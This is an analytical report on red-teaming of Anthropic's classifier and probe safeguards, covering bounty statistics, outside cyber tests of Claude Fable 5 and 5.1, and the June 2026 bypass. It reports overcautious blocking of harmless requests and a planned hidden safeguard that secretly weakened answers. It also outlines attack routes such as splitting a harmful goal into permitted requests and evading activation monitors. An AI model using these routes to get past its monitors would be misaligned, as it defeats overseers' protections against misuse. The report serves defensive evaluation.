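The first bounty lasted two months and tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as one that got detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions, which may explain some of its resistance.

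In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It estimates that the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent 3,700 hours in total.

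Two features of the demonstration made it easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. The grader, a language model, refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions, too few to change the overall findings.

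Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only bounty that ran until May 18. It tested the safeguards for ASL-3, Anthropic's stricter level of protection for models that could help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Government red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they found a range of vulnerabilities, some before deployment and some after.

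### How the later campaigns counted vulnerabilities

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems in January 2026 and needed a measure that would work across red-teaming campaigns of different sizes. They gave red-teamers API access to the protected model and asked for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. The reward depended on how many questions the strategy got the model to answer, and the maximum ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 across campaigns.

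The researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used its answers to create a rubric listing the details a useful answer would contain. Other language models graded the red-teamers' responses against this rubric. A response passed if it contained at least half as many of the listed details as the unprotected model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if its responses passed on more than five of the eight questions.

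The researchers divided the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some people may have joined the programme to get free access to Claude. The query total therefore depends partly on the system under test, since a stricter classifier pushes more users above 5%. Queries are also a rough measure of effort, because a thousand small variations of one idea count as much as a thousand different ideas.

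Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for their final system, meaning a single attack that succeeds on all eight questions. This standard is stricter than the usual definition of a universal jailbreak, which a high-risk vulnerability meets because it gets the system to answer at least six of the eight.

### Four campaigns

| System | Protected model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that passed on all eight |
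|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Only the last system includes a probe. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, at about 114 queries per hour. All four systems were hard to break. Even in the weakest, bounty participants found only one high-risk vulnerability per 53,000 queries.

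The zeros in the last column apply only to the bounty. In a footnote, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries to that system. They sent about a third as many queries to the system with the probe, so its zero is weaker evidence that no such jailbreak exists.

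The four attacks that passed on all eight questions against the oldest system took the red-teamers an average of 27 hours each, by their own accounts, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade of text classifiers took an average of 33 hours to find. The single one in the system with the probe took 30, which the researchers describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. Comparing minimums favours systems with few known vulnerabilities, because the fastest of 13 discoveries is likely to be unusually fast, while a single discovery sets the minimum by itself.

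### Could chance explain the ranking?

The ranking depends on small counts, so this part estimates how often luck alone would produce it. The probabilities were calculated for this report from the published counts and are not figures from the paper.

Suppose a later system were no better than the first and had the same rate of 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. Multiplying that rate by the number of queries, in thousands, gives the expected number of findings, λ. If findings occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding *k* or fewer:

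*P(k or fewer) = e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!)*

For the system with the probe, λ is 198 × 0.0187, or about 3.7. The probability of at most one finding is e^(−3.7) · (1 + 3.7), or about 12%.

| Campaign | Expected at the first system's rate | Found | Probability of so few | Probability if the first rate is also uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 4.2 | 2 | 21% | 25% |
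| Cascade of two text classifiers | 10.6 | 5 | 5% | 11% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.7 | 1 | 12% | 15% |
| All three together | 18.6 | 8 | 0.5% | 4% |

The fourth column is calculated as if the first system's rate were known exactly, but that rate comes from only 13 findings. The last column accounts for this uncertainty. It shows the probability, given the total number of findings in the first and later campaigns, that so few would fall in the later one if both systems had the same true rate.

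Individually, none of the three later systems is clearly better than the first. The evidence is stronger when they are combined, because chance would produce so few findings only about 4% of the time. All three judge the response together with its prompt, so the counts give some support for replacing separate classifiers with an exchange classifier.

These results give almost no support to the order of the later three systems. If the system with the probe had the same true rate as the cascade of text classifiers, its campaign would still produce at most one finding 48% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for a single finding in 198,000 queries runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all the other systems. A larger campaign might not have settled the order either. At its observed rate, the system with the probe would have had about three findings in 569,000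 queries, compared with the cascade's five.

The true probabilities are probably higher than those in the table. Findings are unlikely to be independent, because a red-teamer with one working attack can turn it into another with less effort. This clustering makes counts vary more between campaigns, so large differences are more likely to arise by chance.

### What changed between campaigns

The campaigns also differed in design. For the last two, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unprotected model's detail. They also gave red-teamers practice questions with rubrics, which improved the quality of submissions. These changes should have helped or motivated attackers, and so made the later systems look less robust.

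Other changes could have had the opposite effect. In the last two campaigns, sending queries no longer used up red-teamers' credits, so they may have sent more queries per finding, which would lower the rate. The researchers also reduced the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions. A red-teamer with an attack that worked on six questions might have spent more time trying to extend it, or not submitted it at all. Because some changes could have raised the rates and others could have lowered them, nobody can confidently correct the rates for these changes.

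The protected model changed twice, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4 and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that refuses more on its own would make its classifiers look better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't think the change of model substantially affects the comparison between the first two systems, because the 2025 work had found that the whole system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. The last two campaigns are the fairest pair to compare because they followed the same revised protocol, but the difference between their results is also the easiest to explain by chance.

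Red-teaming a running system can find problems that tests of the classifier alone would miss. During development and red-teaming, the researchers found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, so they advise developers to test the complete system. They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may end up with a classifier that does well on a limited set of cases.

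### Tests of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a similar cascade of a probe and a text classifier to stop cyberattacks. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes tests in which most attackers had to get it to carry out offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete these tasks, so if the more capable Fable 5 failed, its safeguards were most likely the reason. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

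| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Gray Swan, public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Gray Swan, private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
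| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Two efforts of about five days | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The UK institute's red-teamers took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions about topics such as exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The institute calls these results interim and cautions that the time needed does not measure the safeguards' relative robustness, because the test was short and the red-teamers had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

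Another outside partner tested the same launch version with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn requests. On this test alone, the safeguards would have looked perfect for such requests, but skilled people who could adapt their attacks got past them in an afternoon. Developers can train on published jailbreaks, so a classifier that blocks all of them may have learned those jailbreaks particularly well.

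Fixed tests can also hide how late a classifier acts. On ExploitBench, where the tasks involve turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. By then, the model may already have done useful work.

The private bounty had no successes in 2,000 attempts, but this is weak evidence that Fable 5 is harder to attack than the model in the public bounty. The public bounty had two successes in about 100,000 attempts. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 successes on average, so the private bounty would most likely have found none even if the two models were equally robust. Participants in both bounties also lacked some of attackers' usual tools, because they could not automate attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

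Anthropic's own automated attacker was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 that could rewind a conversation after a block and try another approach. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of its tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, compared with 5% for Fable 5. Anthropic attributes the 5% partly to tasks that were simple and had legitimate uses. But the company had trained the classifiers on attacks from its internal automated red-teamers. If those red-teamers resembled the attacker in this test, the 5% may underestimate how often an unfamiliar attacker would succeed.

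Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic asked to attack the safeguards, got a modified Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The company had developed its approach against an earlier version and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. In a separate effort of similar length, it tried a published jailbreaking technique and found no universal jailbreak. Two other companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, did not get any of their assigned tasks completed, though ALICE found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

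These results show that it matters how much a jailbreak unlocks. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic distinguishes three levels. A minor jailbreak gets help with something the classifiers block only as a safety margin, and Anthropic puts the bypass that Amazon reported in June at this level. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range. By the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from their tests.

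### Tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was about as robust as Fable 5 against a revised version of the automated attacker. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the model and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

Its testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that one consisted of work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers requested items that the policy allows individually, without revealing their overall goal. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one by using a less capable model to supply the parts that turned the material into an attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 gave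 the testers little they could not get elsewhere. Still, these sessions are a practical example of the attack that *LLM Censorship* describes, in which an attacker combines permissible answers to get an impermissible one.

In other tests, 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker it had trained on many red-teaming strategies. The attacker got useful information for two of 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and for none of 100 harmful questions. It also produced no working exploits in 24 scenarios based on known software flaws.

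Anthropic now summarises its findings with a draft severity scale from 0 to 4, which it published in July 2026. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. The September system card reports no evidence of a critical (level 4) jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

This is a weaker claim than saying that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to find or hard to use may score below 4. The scale also gives a technique 0 for ease of discovery if a trusted tester keeps it confidential, even if another attacker could rediscover it. Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's final level above its calculated score, which could correct for this. The scale is more suitable for deciding how urgently a company should respond to a jailbreak than for measuring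 how robust a classifier is.

### Automated attackers against human ones

Anthropic had aimed to build a red-teaming method that would outperform the hundreds of participants in its bounties combined. It explained that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than bounties can simulate, including large state-backed teams.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this goal. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

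A bounty that finds few vulnerabilities does not show that few exist. For the cascade of two text classifiers, experts with automated tools had already found universal jailbreaks that bounty participants missed. The October result is more systematic evidence, because the automated system did at least as well on every question and version. The rates from the four earlier campaigns describe what paid volunteers found in a limited time, and a well-equipped attacker might find more.

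Anthropic reports which submission was better in each combination, but not how detailed the answers were or whether one strategy worked on all eight questions, so the result does not mean that the automated system broke all the classifiers. An automated attempt could beat the best human one and still give an attacker little help. The 24 combinations also overlap, because a method that suits one question may win on it against all three generations. Anthropic could presumably let its own system send unlimited queries, but an outside attacker who did the same would risk losing their account.

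A fast automated attacker is useful to defenders even if outsiders could build one too. A developer can run it on each new version of a classifier within two days, before release, and use the attacks it finds as training data. This advantage lasts only while the developer's attacker is at least as good as any that outsiders have.

### What the tests reveal about the probe

Most red-teaming results are about a complete set of safeguards, and many come from systems with no probe.

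| Test | Safeguards under test | Includes a probe? | Could attackers adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bounty and demonstration | Model's refusals and text classifiers | No | Yes |
| First three of the four compared campaigns | Model's refusals and text classifiers | No | Yes |
| Fourth campaign | Model's refusals, probe and text classifier | Yes | Yes |
| About 7,000 stored exchanges | Probe | Yes, by itself | No |
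| Cyber tests of Fable 5 and 5.1 | Model's refusals, probe and text classifier | Yes | In most tests |
| October 2026 comparison | Biological weapons classifiers | Not stated | Yes |

Attackers did not adapt to a probe working alone in any of these tests. The probe's 1.4% attack success rate was measured on stored exchanges, and the low vulnerability rate in the fourth campaign is for the probe and the text classifier combined. Still, an easy way past the probe would probably have led to more findings, so the fourth campaign and the tests of Fable 5 are some evidence that ordinary users cannot easily get past it by rewording their requests.

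The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 against the automated attacker does not show how much the probe contributed, because the two models also differ in training and Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's classifiers block more harmless requests. The probe's task may also have changed in later versions. Anthropic describes Fable 5's probe as escalating suspicious traffic, but Fable 5.1's as escalating anything related to cybersecurity. If so, the later probe works more like OpenAI's topic filter, and its score gives less information about harm.

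All the outside testers attacked the system as users. They could see the model's text and whether the system had blocked them, but not the activations or the probe's score. In research, attackers who could optimise against a model's internals have defeated activation monitors. An attacker who can read the activations and the probe's weights can measure how close each attempt came to evading the probe, rather than learning only whether it was blocked.

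For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, keeping the weights and the probe secret is therefore part of the defence. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without the probe instead of having to fool it, and so could anyone who downloads a model with open weights.

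## Use in deployed models: what is blocked, and at what cost to users

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers blocked answers about a few weapons topics that hardly any legitimate user asks about. In 2026 the company extended the method to cybersecurity and most of biology, where most requests are legitimate and false alarms affect many more people.

### From weapons to other harms

In this table, "falls back" means that a weaker model answers the request instead of the model the user chose.

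| Model | Harm | What happens after a flag | Does Anthropic say it reads activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, from 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons | Blocks | First version read only text |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Cyber misuse, six probes | Monitors | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Cyber misuse, probes by category of use | Monitors | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Cyber misuse | Falls back | Yes |
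| Claude Fable 5 | Biology and chemistry | Falls back | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 | Distillation | Falls back | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 | Frontier AI development | Secretly weakened answers at first, then falls back | Not stated |

According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic rolled out a cheaper and more reliable filtering system in early 2026. That description fits the cascade with a probe, which had run only in shadow mode the previous December.

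The six probes for Opus 4.6 each tracked a different form of cyber misuse and alerted staff without stopping the response. Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview without blocking responses, because it gave that model to vetted defenders whose work includes the techniques a classifier would block. Anthropic began automatically blocking cyber requests with the general-access models that followed Opus 4.6.

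Anyone can use Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, a model that is better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Fable 5's cyber safeguard is a cascade of a probe, which Anthropic says reads Claude's activations, and a text classifier. A developer has to refit the probe for every release. When Anthropic put similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 for a bounty, it kept the text classifier but trained a new probe on that model with the same data.

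Anthropic does not say whether the other three new classifiers work this way. Its launch post calls all of them "separate AI systems", and its August post on the biology classifier describes a constitution and retraining but does not mention activations.

The biology classifier covers much more than the earlier one for weapons. Anthropic says it no longer relies on a narrow list because well-resourced groups may want help with risky research and because the models have become better at real laboratory problems. In one exercise with Mythos 5, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three pairs that had one. With so few pairs, chance could explain the ranking, but the result shows why Anthropic worries about experts in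 neighbouring fields as well as novices.

Distillation means training a rival model on another model's answers. The fourth classifier covers work such as building systems to train the largest models, because Anthropic fears speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. A single request of either kind may be harmless, so these classifiers extend misuse beyond dangerous information.

### Handing the request to a weaker model

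When Fable 5 launched, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead and notified the user. Developers using the main API got a refusal with a coded reason, and could choose to have another model answer instead.

Anthropic's tests of the two models without safeguards give an idea of what a user loses through a fallback:

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
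|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known software flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a memory error in a program without clues | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turn a known Firefox crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

A defender can reproduce a known flaw with little loss of help from the model, but an attacker who wants a working exploit loses most of that help. A refusal would deny help to both. In practice, users may lose more than the table suggests because Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards.

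Biology requests now fall back to the newer Opus 5, but cyber requests still fall back to Opus 4.8. This may be because Opus 5 would help attackers much more than Opus 4.8 would. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 produced a working exploit in 52.4% of attempts on the Firefox task.

Fallbacks also make refusal rates a poor measure of how much the safeguards affect users, because an answer from the weaker model probably does not count as a refusal. In Anthropic's standard test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API. Anthropic said at launch that the new safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so fallbacks could be far more common than refusals, though the test uses a different mix of requests. The 5% limit also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that the earlier weapons system flagged, because a session can contain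 many exchanges and Anthropic was rerouting most biology requests on purpose.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests that get low scores and limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak.

The table uses invented logits to show how. One jailbreak lowers every score by 3 and another lowers every score by 8.

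| Request | Original logit | After the weak jailbreak | After the strong jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a secure login page | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Search a program for flaws | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| Build a chain of exploits | 5 | 2 | −3 |

With a threshold of 4, the classifier blocks only the exploit request, and the weak jailbreak gets that request through. With a threshold of −2, the classifier blocks all three requests. The weak jailbreak then gets the login page and the search for flaws through, but the exploit request still scores well above the threshold, and only the strong jailbreak gets it through.

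The margin protects against jailbreaks that lower a harmful request's score by a limited amount. It does much less against jailbreaks that make the classifier misread the request completely, since the score may fall below any threshold operators could tolerate. Each increase in the margin also blocks more harmless requests than the last as the threshold moves into ordinary traffic, where harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

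Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model because it wanted to release the model quickly, and a broad classifier takes less time to build than a precise one. Anthropic says that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The choice disadvantaged people who work in the restricted fields, but people who used Fable 5 for other work got the model sooner.

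### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

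On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models came back with extra restrictions meant to address the government's concerns. The 19-day loss of access disrupted users much more than any false alarm.

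Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. By this account, the bypass exposed only responses within the safety margin and gave attackers no new capability.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous by themselves, but weaker evidence that the technique is not dangerous. A prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones, and testing other models on the easy flaws cannot rule that out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it published no test on harder targets.

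The exploit demonstration also fits the idea of a margin less well than the search for flaws does. In July, Anthropic published a four-tier scheme that classes writing exploits as high-risk work the classifiers are meant to block, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The bypass was therefore minor because the demonstration added little to what attackers already had, although Anthropic intended to block exploit writing.

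Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The vagueness matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated flags could expose the account, but a 99% block rate alone is not enough to stop a persistent user.

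The episode is also relevant to the claim that a constitution lets a classifier catch broad classes of harm. The classifier already had a category for finding vulnerabilities, yet it missed this way of asking until Anthropic trained it on the technique. The 99% figure measures how well it now recognises that technique, and is weak evidence of how well it would recognise techniques that nobody has reported. False alarms in routine coding and debugging rose at the same time, which suggests that the new classifier caught the technique partly by blocking more work that was similar but harmless.

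The miss is less serious if it was confined to the margin, where Anthropic expects some requests to get through, than if the same technique enabled complex attacks. The company now relies on people to report what the classifier misses, and it opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Anthropic changed what it wanted to block when it released Fable 5.1 in September. The new model lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. If the flaws in Amazon's report were in source code, most of what the bypass unlocked in June would now be permitted.

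### What users and researchers objected to

Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release, and the system sent the question to a weaker model. Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. SC Media reported similar problems with security requests. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that the model rejected anything tangentially related to security, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

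These individual reports were chosen because they were striking, so they do not show how common such errors were. Still, some of the requests the classifiers caught were clearly harmless. Anthropic's own scheme lists secure coding as benign, and a schoolchild's question about protein is not dangerous under any reading of the biology restrictions. Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards would catch harmless requests, and it promised to narrow the safeguards.

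Adjusting the classifier's threshold would not be enough to solve the problem for professional biologists, because their legitimate work can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. In August, Anthropic loosened the classifier for health and school questions but kept the fallback for virology, toxicology and molecular design. It conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

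The safeguard on frontier AI development drew a different complaint because Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to such requests without telling the user. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) quotes, it could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model with a small set of extra weights, or using steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations to change its behaviour, so this safeguard could alter activations, whereas a probe only reads them. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

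Most critics objected to the secrecy more than to the number of requests. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is misaligned. Researchers comparing models could also have unknowingly measured a deliberately weakened one. Within two days, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

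In the apology that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic explains why it originally chose a hidden safeguard. Attackers can test a visible safeguard until they find a way past it, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and cause few false alarms. The point about attackers is sound, and Anthropic hides the results of self-assessment from users for a similar reason. But self-assessment does not change the answer. When a safeguard secretly weakens answers, users who trigger it by mistake cannot tell, so they do not complain, and outsiders cannot check whether false alarms are rare. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

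Business customers also objected to data retention. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from customers for whom it had previously stored nothing. It wanted the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. After complaints, it announced a system in which customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and by default do any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retained.

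*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5, the next model Anthropic released for general use, as addressing many of these complaints, including the frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions. Many users could avoid Fable's strictest safeguards by choosing Opus 5, which is slightly less capable.

### How far the false alarms have fallen

Anthropic has reported large reductions since the launch of Fable 5:

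| Change | Compared with | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| New biology classifier, August 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Earlier cyber safeguards on Fable 5 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks |

The November figures come from early tests in Claude's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, a tool for office work. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overall reduction in blocks as about 55%. If nearly all blocks were for cyber or biology, about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 must have been for cyber, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

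Multiplying the successive reductions would put cyber blocks at roughly 16% of their earlier level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at roughly 9% (0.15 × 0.6). This assumes the tests covered similar products and users, which is only partly true.

These figures count interventions, including correct ones, so they do not give the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block. A count can fall because the classifier has become more accurate, because the operators have raised the threshold, or because the developer now permits something it used to restrict. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September reduction to the decision to allow searches for software flaws. The count could also fall as professionals whose requests often trigger the safeguards move to versions with fewer restrictions.

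A test on traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive gives better evidence of accuracy. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this traffic than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, so it accepted some of the remaining false alarms deliberately.

The new boundary is also easier for a classifier to apply. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often do not. The classifier can detect from the conversation which kind of code a user has supplied, but not whether the user has permission to test the system. The rule still blocks ordinary work for the legitimate researchers who study compiled programs.

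On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the safeguards account for the gap of about five points, apart from random variation. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a score of zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened, since one false alarm in a long automated task can waste all the work before it.

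According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, blocks fell without a loss of protection. But the published figures for blocks are much more specific than the evidence for equal robustness, and a classifier that let more through would produce the same drop.

Anthropic's other remedy is to verify who users are. Its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program give vetted professionals access to models with looser safeguards. Vetting provides information that no classifier can get from a conversation, but it excludes people who cannot get verified. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so defenders doing the same job elsewhere had to use a weaker model.

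### What other developers deploy

OpenAI also reads activations in deployed models. For some higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a flag pauses the text for a second check. After a false alarm, a user whose text passes that check waits a little longer but still gets the better model's answer. If the second check also wrongly flags the text, the user gets no answer, whereas Anthropic's fallback would provide one from a weaker model.

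Google DeepMind has reported misuse probes in public versions of Gemini since January 2026. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested was an experiment, so Gemini's users may encounter a different arrangement. The error rates they reported come from test prompts and are not estimates of how often Gemini interrupts security professionals.

All three companies use activations to detect cyber misuse, and OpenAI also uses them for biology and chemistry. Their figures on how users are affected are hard to compare, because an intervention may mean a pause, a refusal or an answer from a different model. A developer that mainly switches users to a different model but reports only refusals will appear to disrupt users the least.
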